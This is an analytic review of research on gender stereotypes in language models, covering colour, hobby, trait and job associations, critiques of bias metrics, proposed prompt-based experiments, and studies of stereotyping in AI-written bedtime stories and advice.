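Scores varied widely between versions of the model. The scale on the published charts goes up to 0.35 for the chat model but only 0.002 for the basic model of the same size. The basic model may have been unlikely to use a pronoun next, so its low scores don't mean that it had no association with pink.

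Kalhor and Bahrak got more striking results when they asked four models to name a story character who likes a certain colour. In both Persian and English, pink and purple produced mostly female names, often close to 100%. Black produced noticeably fewer. The researchers point out that people in Iran tend to see black as masculine.

Whether the models exaggerate depends on the character's age, which the prompt doesn't give. If the Swiss figures are a rough guide, a 95% share of female names would be accurate for ten-year-olds who like pink or purple, but far too high for adults, for whom the figure was 61%. The comparison is loose because a character can like pink without having it as a favourite colour.

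Purple was only mildly associated with women in the embeddings, but the models chose female names for it almost as consistently as for pink. The models may have learned a stronger stereotype from other text, but asking them for a name could also have caused the difference.

### Names, rare words and missing pronouns

Rose, Ruby, Violet and Olive are both colours and women's names. A model that has to name a character who likes purple might choose Violet because the name fits the colour, as Elsa fits figure skating. Kalhor and Bahrak found more female names in answers about colours in English than in Persian, and suggest that English colour names are the reason. But the problem also exists in Persian, where the word for purple is *banafsh* and Banafsheh is a woman's name. The effect can also produce male names. One of the published English answers for a character who likes green is "Oliver",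 which contains "olive".

Some colour words on Dong and colleagues' list, including "violet", "ruby" and "olive", are also names, which can distort tests that count pronouns. A model could read "My friend likes violet" as a sentence about someone called Violet and continue with "her", and the test would count that as evidence about the friend. "Ruby" is also a programming language, so a model might continue with a remark about a software developer. Dong and colleagues put "olive" in what seems to be the male half of the list, so an association with the name Olive would work against the expected stereotype.

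Rare words such as "aubergine" cause a different error. The model has little data on them, so its pronouns will mostly reflect its default gender skew. If that skew is strong, the colour could look heavily gendered even if the word had no effect.

The third problem is that a model can continue a sentence about a colour by describing the colour rather than the person, as happened with the music in the harp sentence. After "My friend likes teal", it may describe the sea or suggest matching curtains. Kalhor and Bahrak avoided this problem by asking for a name, and they used only common colours, but their method is the most exposed to the overlap between colours and names.

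### A better test

A test could avoid all three problems with common colour words, no request for a name, and a prompt that stops where a pronoun for the friend is the natural next word. For example:

"My friend's favourite colour is pink. My friend was late today because"

The phrase "favourite colour" prevents the model from treating "orange" as a fruit. The second sentence is the same for every colour, and because it has nothing to do with colours, the continuation is likely to be about the friend. The 11 basic colour words are all common, and few people have them as first names.

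A baseline prompt of "My friend has a favourite colour", followed by the same second sentence, would account for the default gender skew. Researchers should also report how often the model chooses "they" or no pronoun.

Varying the prompt would help to interpret the results. Replacing "my friend" with "my colleague" or "the new pupil in my class" would let researchers compare the results separately with adults' and children's real preferences. A prompt about a friend who walked past a pink wall would show how much of the effect comes from merely mentioning the colour. "My friend prefers blue to pink" would test whether blue is masculine only in contrast with pink.

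Researchers could also replace the colour word with a hex code, the six-character code that specifies a colour on a web page. If the code for pink had the same effect as the word, the association would be with the colour itself, not only the word. This seems feasible, because *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (2024) used hex codes to test GPT-4 and found that its ratings matched people's well, even for abstract concepts such as love. But the paper calls the codes a coarse substitute for seeing a colour, so a weak effect could just mean that the model failed to identify the colour from its code.

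Rating tasks like the one given to GPT-4 could include "woman" and "man" among the concepts, but they would measure whether a model knows the stereotype rather than whether the model applies it. The ratings may also be less reliable for some kinds of association. *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (2024) compared models with Japanese participants and found relatively poor agreement on words for impressions and emotions.

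Few newer studies of colour test whether models link colours with genders. *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias* (2025) examined how models that process images judge people by colour and by gender. The models rated red images as less warm than blue ones, and most rated images of women as less warm than images of men. These are separate effects, and neither shows a link between a colour and a gender. *When Do LLM Personas Support Visualization Design?* (2026) tested whether giving a model a personality changes the colours it picks for charts, but did not look at gender. Bolzoni and Capraro's combined scores don't isolate colours.

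### Other cultures and languages

Language models associate pink with women in both English and Persian. Because the same model handles both languages, the association in Persian may come from English training text. A Persian model trained on little or no English would be a better test of what Persian text contributes.

The evidence is mixed on whether sex differences in people's colour preferences vary by culture. *Sex differences in color preferences transcend extreme differences in culture and ecology* (2014) compared Polish adults with the Yali, a people in Papua. In the two groups combined, women most often chose red (21%) and men blue (19%), and the sexes differed significantly within each group. Witzel (2015), in a commentary on *An experimental study of gender and cultural differences in hue preference*, disputes that sex differences vary by culture. Davis and colleagues' results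 suggest that they do, but those results concern children, and the difference in the Australian group was specific to pink. Boys and girls didn't differ significantly when choosing between red and blue.

Red might reveal more than pink about cultural differences in models. In the English embeddings, red was associated with men, though not strongly enough to count as extreme. *Red background color biases gender categorization of human faces* (2023) reports that in Japan, signs for women's lavatories are often red or pink and those for men's are often blue or green. If models pick up local conventions, "My friend's favourite colour is red" should produce more female answers in Japanese than in English, relative to each language's baseline.

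## How strong these associations are compared with those for jobs

Five studies have each tested their models on both jobs and at least one other kind of association, and their results differ on which is strongest. *GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) has the fullest set of tests, with 14 run on 12 models, including tests of both jobs and personality traits. The table compares the studies.

| Study | Models compared | What the score measures | Result |
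|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, 2024 | 10 | Share of continuations with a gender word | Jobs highest, then hobbies; colours and traits lower |
| Shan and colleagues | 22 | Evenness of pronouns (1 is perfectly even) | Jobs 0.27; traits, hobbies and colours together 0.42 |
| Pikuliak | 12 | How far characters' genders follow stereotypes | Jobs 0.67; traits 0.19 |
| Kalhor and Bahrak | 4 | Imbalance between male and female names | Sports highest |
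| *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* | 5 | Share of items with a significant gender difference | Traits 86%; jobs 56% |

The averages for Shan and colleagues and for Pikuliak were calculated from their published scores for individual models. Each study has its own scale, so numbers can't be compared across rows. On Shan and colleagues' scale, a lower score means more bias.

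### Three studies that put jobs first

Dong and colleagues ranked the categories by GAS, which counts how often a model uses any gender word. They showed the ranking in a chart without numbers, so readers can only estimate the gaps between categories by eye. Each model's score for a category depends on 40 continuations, one per word, so a single extra "she" can raise it by 2.5 percentage points.

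The researchers suggest that rare words lowered the scores for personality traits as well as colours, but their two examples, "pastel" and "aubergine", are colours. The personality list is mostly everyday words such as "caring", "strong" and "polite", so rarity is a poor explanation for its low score.

Dong and colleagues conclude from the uneven results that template prompts are unsuitable, because the measured bias depends so much on the topic and the wording. This is a fair objection to giving a model a single score, but in a comparison between topics, the unevenness could be a real finding. The bigger problem is that GAS ignores the balance between "he" and "she".

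Shan and colleagues measured the balance between pronouns and found that pronouns were more one-sided for jobs than for the other categories in 20 of 22 models. The exceptions were Claude 3 Haiku, which scored 0.42 for jobs and 0.31 for the other categories, and GPT-4o, which scored 0.41 and 0.37.

For jobs, the direction of the imbalance clearly followed the stereotypes. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote "she" in more than 45% of continuations about female-dominated jobs and "he" in fewer than 4%. The researchers don't give the same breakdown for traits, hobbies and colours.

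However, Dong and colleagues' choice of words favours jobs. The 80 occupations, such as dental hygienist and brickmason, all have a clear gender imbalance in the US workforce, whereas the lists for the other categories include mild words such as "reliable", "adaptable" and "teal". Jobs would probably come first in such a comparison even if a model treated equally strong stereotypes about jobs and hobbies the same way.

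Some of the scores also fall outside the formula's range of 0.10 to 0.60 for a choice between "he" and "she". Phi-3 scored 0.72 for traits, hobbies and colours, and Llama 4 scored 0.08 for jobs. The high score could come from prompts that never led to "he" or "she". If the researchers entered a share of zero for every pronoun for those prompts, the formula would give 0.90, which looks almost perfectly fair. This wouldn't explain the scores below 0.10. The paper's appendix describes Phi-3's 0.72 as a high level of stereotyping, although by the paper's definition it is the fairest score for traits, hobbies and colours.

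Pikuliak came closest to asking about jobs and traits in the same way. The prompts asked for help with a profile of a character who had a particular job, such as software developer, or a particular trait, such as being nurturing. Pikuliak decided which answers were stereotypical using a 2003 study of how people perceive jobs and several published lists of masculine and feminine traits, including Bem's. The lowest job score for any model was 0.57, and the highest trait score was 0.32. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.57 for jobs and 0.00 for traits.

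Default gender skew might account for some of this gap. The models wrote more women than men, and a model that makes nearly every character a woman has little room to treat male and female stereotypes differently. The published figures allow a rough check, on two assumptions that fit the numbers well:

- The stereotype score is the share of men among characters with male-stereotyped jobs or traits, minus the share of men among those with female-stereotyped ones.
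- A separate score for overall imbalance is the distance between the share of men and 50%.

On that reading, men made up about 34% of the characters in the job test and 23% in the trait test. If half the prompts are stereotypically male, the highest possible stereotype score is twice the overall share of men, reached when every man has a male-stereotyped job or trait. That maximum is 0.67 for jobs and 0.46 for traits, and the actual averages were 0.67 and 0.19. So the models separated the jobs about as completely as their overall share of men allowed, but reached only about two-fifths of the maximum for traits. The default explains part of the gap, but a large difference remains.

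The word lists could explain some of the remaining difference. One of the trait lists comes from a 2011 study of the wording of job advertisements, and people might consider many of its words only mildly masculine or feminine. Nobody has checked whether the traits are as strongly stereotyped as the jobs.

### Two studies that don't

Kalhor and Bahrak concluded that sports were the most rigid of their four categories. But for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the skew index was close to its maximum of 1 for professions, colours and sports. Scores that close to the maximum can't be used to tell which association is strongest, because a stronger association could hardly score higher.

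Each category has only ten items, so the choice of items also has a large effect on the index. Suppose nine sports each produce names of only one gender and the tenth produces an even mix, which gives an index of 0.90. Replacing three of the one-sided sports with evenly mixed ones would lower it to 0.60. The actual list includes wrestling, boxing, gymnastics and figure skating, all of which have strong gender stereotypes.

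The prompts for sports and colours were framed as stories, while those for professions were not. This may also have raised the scores, because a story can lead a model to choose a name that suits the character.

The paper's abstract reports greater disparities in Persian, but the index is higher in English for three of the four models. The mismatch probably arises because the researchers use "disparity" in two senses. For example, if 30% of the names for a category were female in Persian and 90% in English, the index would be 0.40 for Persian and 0.80 for English, but someone looking for underrepresentation of women would call the Persian result more unequal.

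The vision-and-language assistants reverse the order of jobs and traits. The 86% and 56% in the table are averages for five models, measured before the researchers tried to debias them. Work skills came last, at 48%. These figures cover only half of each word list, or about ten traits and 20 jobs per model.

This result is surprising because the jobs, which came from WinoBias, have well-known gender imbalances, whereas the researchers chose the traits because they were common words with a clearly positive or negative meaning. But the percentages show only how many differences were statistically significant, not how large they were. For example, a model might be two percentage points more likely to call women friendly, generous and creative, and 40 points more likely to call them suited to half of the jobs on a list. If all these differences were significant, the model would score 100% for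 traits and 50% for jobs, although its job associations are much stronger.

Facial expressions in the photographs could also have raised the figure for traits, since a smile is more relevant to friendliness than to carpentry.

### Why the same model can produce different rankings

Much of the conflict comes from how often a prompt leads to a gender word. The invented figures below show how one model might continue 100 sentences in each category, all containing words stereotyped as female.

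| Category | "she" | "he" | No gender word | Share with a gender word | Imbalance between "she" and "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 0.50 |
| Hobbies | 36 | 24 | 40 | 60% | 0.20 |
| Colours | 18 | 2 | 80 | 20% | 0.80 |

Continuations about jobs are by far the most likely to contain a gender word, and those about colours are the least likely. But the imbalance between the pronouns is greatest for colours. When the model does give a gender to someone who likes pink, for example, it nearly always chooses "she".

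The naming test has no "no gender word" column, because every prompt asks for a name and the classification tools label every name as male or female. This could be why colours ranked low in Dong and colleagues' results but produced names heavily skewed towards one gender in Kalhor and Bahrak's. Both results could hold if models seldom mention the gender of someone who likes pink but strongly favour one gender when a prompt asks for a name.

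Dong and colleagues came close to separating the two effects in 2023. They counted female, male, neutral and nonsensical continuations separately, but their published chart combines jobs, traits, hobbies and colours. Their results for individual words use the divergence, which mixes the two effects.

There is fairly good evidence that jobs have stronger gender associations than personality traits in text. Pikuliak used almost the same prompt for both and found a large gap in every model. The evidence on hobbies and colours is much weaker. Models mention gender more often with jobs than with hobbies or colours, but their choices could be just as one-sided for hobbies and colours, or more so.

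### Does job bias predict the other biases?

If models with strong job stereotypes also had strong stereotypes about everything else, developers could test only for job stereotypes. None of the five studies reports whether the two are correlated, but two include tables with enough data to calculate the correlation. The correlations Pikuliak publishes compare whole models with each other rather than one kind of bias with another.

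Across Shan and colleagues' 22 models, the score for jobs has a linear correlation of 0.71 with the score for traits, hobbies and colours. Because there are so few models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.4 to 0.9.

A correlation of 0.71 means that job scores account for about half of the variation in the other scores. Guessing the average for every model would give a typical error of about 0.14, and predicting from the job scores would reduce that only to about 0.10. The table shows three pairs of models with nearly identical job scores.

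| Model | Jobs | Traits, hobbies and colours |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Zephyr | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Claude 3 Haiku and Zephyr seem equally biased if judged only by their job scores, but their scores for the other categories are far apart.

The relationship is also weaker among the nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with a correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.84 among the other 13 models. Without Gemini 1.5 Flash, the correlation among the commercial models falls to about zero. The remaining eight all score between 0.31 and 0.40 for traits, hobbies and colours, so there is little variation to predict.

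Part of the overall correlation may come from models' default pronoun preferences rather than from stereotypes. Llama 4's strong preference for "she" lowers both of its scores, whether or not it links nursing or knitting with women. A study that corrected for these defaults could find a weaker correlation, or a stronger one if the defaults are masking part of it.

Pikuliak's results show how much the form of a test matters. Besides the profiles based on jobs and traits, Pikuliak also used profiles of characters with a motto, such as "I am emotional". The mottoes came from GEST, which Rowe and colleagues translated for EuroGEST. Another test turned these statements into multiple-choice questions about whether men, women or neither were more likely to say them. The correlations below come from the scores of all 12 models.

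| Tests compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Trait profiles and motto profiles | 0.85 |
| Job profiles and trait profiles | 0.60 |
| Job profiles and motto profiles | 0.57 |
| Job profiles and multiple-choice questions | −0.65 |
| Motto profiles and multiple-choice questions | −0.61 |

Models that stereotyped more when writing about jobs also tended to stereotype more when writing about traits, but less in the multiple-choice questions. Subject matter can't explain this difference, because the motto profiles and the multiple-choice questions used the same statements. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest multiple-choice score, at 0.69, and the lowest scores for trait and motto profiles. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest multiple-choice score, at 0.11, and the highest score for jobs.

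The multiple-choice test may mainly measure how readily a model picks "neither". A small model that struggles with the format might also score low by choosing answers nearly at random. With only 12 models, none of these correlations is precise. For jobs and traits, the 95% confidence interval runs from nearly 0 to almost 0.9.

Even between two tests of job stereotypes, a model's score on one doesn't predict its score on the other. The same 12 models all scored at least 0.57 for job stereotypes when they wrote about characters with jobs, but at most 0.04 when they ranked CVs for a vacancy. Pikuliak argues for measuring each kind of gender bias separately, partly because models can behave very differently in situations that seem alike.

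Among the vision-and-language assistants, BakLLaVA is an even clearer exception. It tied with Bunny-8B as the most biased model on personality traits, with both showing significant differences for 95% of them. For jobs, the figure was 78% for Bunny-8B but under 40% for BakLLaVA. A test of jobs alone would have placed BakLLaVA among the less biased models.

A job test can therefore give a rough warning about a model, especially if the other tests also ask the model to write freely, but it isn't accurate enough to replace them.

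### An experiment that would settle the ranking

A fair comparison would start by having the same group of people rate every job, trait, hobby and colour on one scale, for instance from −3 ("almost certainly a man") to 3 ("almost certainly a woman"). The question would have to match the one put to the models, such as how likely someone who knits is to be a woman.

Researchers already have ratings like these for jobs, from a 2003 study of perceptions that both Pikuliak and Chen and colleagues used. But those ratings are more than 20 years old, and a comparison needs new ones that cover all four categories.

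The prompts would then differ only in the description of the friend:

- "My friend works as a nurse."
- "My friend is a gentle person."
- "My friend's hobby is knitting."
- "My friend's favourite colour is pink."

Each prompt would continue with "My friend was late today because", and each category would need its own baseline, such as "My friend has a job" or "My friend has a hobby". Without a baseline, a model's strong default to one gender could hide the differences between categories. In Chen and colleagues' stories, for example, the median share of male characters was below 20% for every model.

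Researchers could then fit a line for each model and category:

log(probability of "she" ÷ probability of "he") = a + b × rating

Here, a is the model's lean for a word that people consider neutral, and b is how strongly the model responds to the stereotype. In this invented example, each extra point on the human scale multiplies the ratio of "she" to "he" by the same amount:

| Category | Ratio for a word rated 0 | Effect of each point | Ratio for a word rated 2 | Ratio for a word rated 3 |
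|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 2 to 1 | × 3 | 18 to 1 | 54 to 1 |
| Hobbies | 2 to 1 | × 3 | 18 to 1 | 54 to 1 |
| Colours | 2 to 1 | × 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 | 6.75 to 1 |

The model responds equally strongly to stereotypes about jobs and hobbies. But if the job list contains many words rated 3 and the hobby list stops at 2, a simple average would make jobs look much more biased. Comparing the values of b avoids this problem. The simple average is still worth reporting because people may well hold stronger stereotypes about jobs, in which case users would see more extreme associations in ordinary text.

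Colours would be the hardest category to match. English has few common colour words, and people may not consider any of them strongly masculine. Researchers could limit the comparison to the range of ratings that all four categories cover, but the estimate for colours would still be less certain than the others.

Researchers would report answers with "they" or no pronoun separately, and test reasoning models with reasoning switched on and off. For models whose probabilities aren't available, running each prompt 100 times would estimate the share of each type of answer to within about ten percentage points.

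The newest models in the five existing comparisons, such as Llama 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, date from spring 2025, so even a reliable ranking from those studies might not apply to current models. Testing whether a model's job bias predicts its biases about personality, hobbies and colours would take several dozen models from many developers, since versions of the same model share much of their training and are likely to have similar biases.

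Existing text studies find stronger associations for jobs than for the other categories. If b were highest for jobs in most of the models, this gap would reflect a real difference in how models treat jobs. If b were about the same in every category, the gap would come from the job word lists being more strongly stereotyped and the job prompts producing more pronouns.

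## Where the associations appear in stories and advice

People ask chatbots for bedtime stories, scripts and advice, and few ask them to finish a sentence such as "My friend likes knitting". These requests often mention the gender of the person the text is for. A model can then apply a stereotype in the other direction, from gender to traits or activities, by giving a girl different ones from a boy. Longer texts also contain several characters and many details, so counting one pronoun is not enough to measure stereotyping in them.

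### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, had 16 models write bedtime stories for a daughter or a son. Each prompt asked for 100 to 200 words with one main character and a clear moral. It also named one of 12 storytellers, such as a mother or an uncle, and the family's country of origin, one of 35. Each model wrote five stories for every combination of child, storyteller and country, for a total of 67,200, of which 62,873 passed the researchers' filters.

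You can't tell from the word "daughter" whether a child likes astronomy or looking after animals. The researchers' standard is that gender alone should not systematically narrow the abilities, activities and roles in the stories a child is offered. The standard still allows personal stories, such as one about ballet if a parent asks for it.

The researchers counted how often each story used words from published dictionaries of agentic and communal language, and from others covering sociability, morality, ability and assertiveness. They divided each count by the length of the text and compared stories that shared the same model, storyteller and country. The table gives the number of matching words per 1,000 tokens and the adjusted difference.

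| Kind of word | Stories for daughters | Stories for sons | Difference for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communal | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Sociable | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Able | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Assertive | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Moral | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |

These differences are too small for a parent to notice in a single 150-word story. A son's story contains about 5.2 agentic words and a daughter's about 4.8, a difference of one word every two or three stories.

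Still, the ratio of agentic to communal words was higher for sons than for daughters in all 15 models with enough usable stories, and significantly so in 14. Across the models, the ratio was about 16% higher for sons, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was about 49% higher. Similar differences in the ratio sometimes came from different word choices. GPT-4.1 used about as many agentic words for sons as for daughters but fewer communal ones, while Gemma 3 12B used more agentic words for sons and about as many communal ones.

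The pattern also held on average for every storyteller and every country, although its size varied. The gap in agentic words was close to zero for families from the Philippines and about 16% for families from Iran. The gap in sociable words was larger in fathers' stories than in grandmothers' stories.

Sons' stories also had 19% more words for immoral behaviour. The vision-and-language assistants similarly tended to link bad traits with men. However, the researchers counted words across the whole story, whichever character they described, and many of these words could be about a villain. The hero may also be a different gender from the child listening.

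Career words were more than twice as common in sons' stories, but the career list had only eight words, which appeared just 320 times in more than 62,000 stories, so this is weak evidence of a difference. The dictionaries also have no category for hobbies, sports or colours, so the study can't show whether sons hear more about football or daughters more about dancing.

Three reviewers compared 50 pairs of stories to check whether readers notice the differences found by counting words. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.67 with the counts for communal language. The correlations for agentic language (0.25) and ability (0.04) could not be distinguished from zero. The finding that daughters get warmer stories is therefore better supported than the finding that sons get more active heroes.

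The researchers also examined the internal calculations of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They could tell from these calculations whether the story was for a daughter or a son, but swapping that information at three points in the network didn't reliably change the words the model used.

*He’s tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026) describes a smaller test of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, using 112 story prompts. Men in the stories had plans, ambitions and futures, while women had emotions, relationships and people to care for. The shed in the title is a leisure stereotype of a kind that word counts based on the dictionaries can't detect. But the article is an opinion piece based on the writers' reading of the stories, so it offers examples more than measurements.

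### Stories with almost no female characters

Models can also leave out female characters. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of stories about talking animals. The researchers gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1, the opening of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere. They used seven animals and four places, and collected 23,800 continuations.

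In these animal stories, 57% of the characters had no gender, 41% were male and 2% were female. Among the characters with a gender, about 95% were male. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 made over 60% of their characters male, while Olmo 3 left 85% without a gender. Cats were the animal most often female, at 7%. By contrast, most characters in Chen and colleagues' stories about people with jobs were women.

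People also tend to make animals male, but not to this extent. Of the 13 most common animals in 300 popular children's books, most were usually male, but cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female. When 1,300 people continued similar openings, every animal was more likely to be male. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suspects that AI companies have taught models to avoid gender when it is unclear, and that this removed the female animals but left many male ones. This is hard to check because the companies are secretive, but researchers could investigate it in Olmo 3, which is open source.

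Having too few female characters is a separate problem from stereotyping characters. For example, a collection of 100 stories about mice could have 50 female mice who all bake and 50 male mice who all explore, which is a complete stereotype despite the equal numbers. Another collection could have two female mice and 98 male mice, all of whom explore. It would have no stereotype about activities, but a girl reading it would find hardly any characters of her own gender. Changing what the mice do would improve only the first collection, and adding female mice would improve only the second.

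Common bias scores can miss this kind of absence. Olmo 3 gave few animals a gender, and most of those were male, but it would still do well on the Gender Attribute Score, which treats any mention of gender as bias. A stereotype score would also be unreliable, because 2% of the characters is a small sample for judging how a model portrays female animals.

### What ChatGPT advised girls and boys

Advice can affect a user's decisions more directly than a story can. Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026), a Finnish news report, describes how the children's rights organisation Plan International tested ChatGPT 5.3. The testers used a private browser window so that earlier conversations would not influence the answers.

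ChatGPT suggested careers such as nursing and childcare to users who seemed to be girls, and careers such as medicine and firefighting to boys. It also encouraged boys to ask for higher pay. In answers about managing weight, it more often recommended light exercise such as walking and dancing to girls, and strength training and competitive sport to boys. It sometimes warned girls about eating disorders but never warned boys.

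Of these results, the exercise advice most resembles the sports associations in the naming tests, although here the model started from the gender and suggested the activity. The missing warnings show that a stereotype can also harm the group it doesn't mention. The researchers say the omissions could reinforce the mistaken idea that eating disorders mainly affect girls.

Demokraatti doesn't report how many questions the testers asked or how often the answers differed, so it's unclear whether ChatGPT's advice on exercise was more or less stereotyped than its advice on careers.

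Other tests also found differences in advice about work. In a preprint described by Macao News, five models suggested different target salaries for a man and a woman with identical profiles. The communications consultancy LLYC reports in *AI amplifies gender bias for young women* (2026), published for International Women's Day, that models described young women as fragile in 56% of cases and steered them towards the social sciences. A consultancy's report is weaker evidence than a research paper, but its finding on careers agrees with Plan International's.

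### Accurate answers, but too many men in scripts

A model can describe people's beliefs about gender accurately and still write text that doesn't match them. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each of 12 jobs and 10 domestic activities in their country (*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, 2026). People answered on a scale from −2 ("almost always" men) to 2 ("almost always" women).

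The researchers put the same questions to eight models. They also asked the models to create material for films, podcasts, videos and images showing, for example, a Kenyan person doing one of the tasks. These prompts didn't mention gender, so the models could choose the main character's gender or leave it open.

When the five general-purpose models were asked directly, their answers agreed well with those of the people surveyed, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation fell by about 0.23 on average across all eight models when they wrote media, and the scores moved 0.72 points towards men on the four-point range. The table shows the average share of men across the 22 tasks for the five general-purpose models, alongside a figure from studies of real films and television.

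| Source | Share of men |
|---|---|
| Models answering directly | 44% |
| Models writing media | 66% |
| Film and television | about 75% |

The first figure is approximate because the researchers had to convert survey answers into percentages, counting "most often" men as 75% male. But for at least some tasks, the shift was too large for the conversion to explain. For cooks, the share of men rose from 16% in direct answers to 79% in the media.

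The shift towards men also varied with the language of the prompt. For prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria, it was small and not statistically significant in English, four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba, and about twice as large in Swahili. Hausa had no such effect. Testing only in English would therefore miss most of the problem for many users.

Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the models imitate the films and other media in their training data. One exception, UlizaLlama3, is consistent with this. It is a Swahili model trained further on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers, and it moved towards women when it wrote media. But the researchers didn't vary the training data themselves, so other differences between the models could also explain the result.

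The domestic activities in the survey are chores, not hobbies, but the results suggest that asking models directly whether women or men are more likely to play the flute or like pink may not reveal the associations in their stories. A model might answer much as people do and still write stories in which most flautists are men.

### Do short tests predict longer texts?

*Bias in Language Models* uses a short test and longer writing tasks to look for gender stereotypes about jobs. The short test gives a model an opening such as "accountant is" and compares the probabilities of male and female words coming next. The longer tasks ask for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant, a profile of an accountant who uses a product, and an English-learning exercise about an accountant.

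The researchers used 40 jobs and three scores, which measured the distance from an equal split, the overall lean towards men or women, and how closely the results followed job stereotypes. They then ranked seven models on the short test and on each longer task. A correlation of 1 between the short-test ranking and a longer-task ranking would mean the two were identical.

| Longer task | Distance from equal split | Overall lean | Stereotype |
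|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The correlations averaged 0.12, and none was statistically significant. The researchers also considered a developer who uses the short test to choose the least biased of three Llama 2 models. The developer would have chosen correctly in three of the nine comparisons, the same rate expected from guessing.

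With only seven models, though, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. The study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, such as the 0.57 correlation for the overall lean in bedtime stories. The models are also old and come from only two families, Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM. The results give developers no reason to trust the short test, but they don't prove it has no value.

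Even the longer tasks hardly predicted each other, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18 in a comparison that also included GPT-4 and Mixtral. A model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write unbalanced user profiles. Length may therefore not be the main problem, and any single test, short or long, may be a poor guide to a model's behaviour in other uses.

The same doubt applies to tests of traits, hobbies and colours, most of which use short prompts. In "My friend likes quilting", the hobby is almost the only information about the friend. In a story, the quilter might also have a job, a family and a name, and the user may already have chosen the character's gender. The quilting association could then disappear or appear elsewhere, such as in the hobbies the model gives a grandmother.

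A high score on the "My friend" probe is therefore good evidence that a model has learned an association, but poor evidence of how often users will see it. Researchers could test this by using the same list of hobbies in short prompts, stories and gift suggestions, and checking whether the same models are the most biased each time. They could start with texts like the user profiles in *Bias in Language Models*, which analysed only the pronouns, although its prompt also asked for each person's gender and hobbies. Counting which hobbies the models gave to women and men would be an easy first test.

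### The argument that these associations do harm

Few people would claim that one stereotyped bedtime story damages a child. The more serious argument is that the harm builds up gradually, and it depends on three premises:

- The texts reach a lot of people.
- Repeated cues shape what children think is for them.
- Small cues add up.

There is good evidence that AI reaches many children. Global Issues' *Children are turning to AI for homework* (2026) reports UNICEF estimates that at least 20 million children in ten countries have used AI, including 13 million who used it for schoolwork and about two million who asked for advice about their worries. However, about half of the children in these countries have not used AI (UNICEF Innocenti, 2026). The survey covered internet users aged 12 to 17, so it leaves out the younger children most likely to hear bedtime stories. It also doesn't show how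 often the answers children get contain gender stereotypes.

Children pick up ideas about gender early. Science in School (2026) reproduces results showing that girls, from the age of six, were less likely than boys to associate their own gender with being very smart. *Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a study in which third-grade girls rated their own mathematical ability lower than boys rated theirs. Neither finding shows where the children got these ideas. Davis and colleagues' comparison of children's liking for pink in different societies is more direct evidence of cultural influence.

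Some children also report that media affects their behaviour. In a Plan International UK survey described in Hits Radio's *Online feeds telling young people ‘how they should look and behave’*, 32% of girls and 23% of boys said online content had stopped them acting, dressing or behaving as they wanted. But the survey covered online content in general, and people can misjudge what influences them.

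Readers can recognise a stereotype without accepting it. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had 1,060 American adults chat with models instructed to seem more or less masculine or feminine. Some participants treated an interest in basketball or yoga as a sign of gender, even though they knew they were talking to an AI. Others questioned their own reasoning, including a woman who took football as a masculine cue and then remembered that she had watched a game the day before. A six-year-old might be less likely to make that correction, but the study didn't include children.

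None of this shows that stories written by AI change what children want to do, and Muthukumarana and colleagues state that their results don't establish psychological harm. A direct test would randomly assign families to ordinary or balanced AI stories for several months, then compare the children's interest in various activities.

The ratio of agentic to communal words was higher for sons in all 15 models, so switching to another chatbot would probably not help. Small cues are more likely to add up when they point the same way, whereas if one model gave daughters more adventurous stories and another gave them fewer, the effects might cancel out for a child who heard both.

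Suppose a child hears one 150-word story every night for a year. At the average rates in *Once Upon a Bias*, a son would hear about 1,910 agentic words and a daughter about 1,760. The gap is 150 words over the year, but it stays at 8.5% however many stories they hear. If children respond to the overall balance of what they hear, a year of stories may have little more effect than a week of them. The imbalance is much larger in the animal stories. If each night's story had one animal character, a child would meet about 150 male animals in a year and only seven female ones.

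### Compared with losing a job

Even if all three premises are true, a stereotype about a hobby or a colour seems far less harmful than a lost job. An applicant rejected by a biased program loses income and perhaps years of experience, while a girl whose story features a pink dragon suffers almost no harm, and her parents can ask for a green one in seconds. On this view, researchers with limited time should test hiring and salary advice first.

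This objection is hard to answer for a single colour association. No evidence here connects a model's association of girls with pink to any later loss. Millions of children use AI, but their number doesn't answer the objection without some evidence that the association harms each of them at least slightly.

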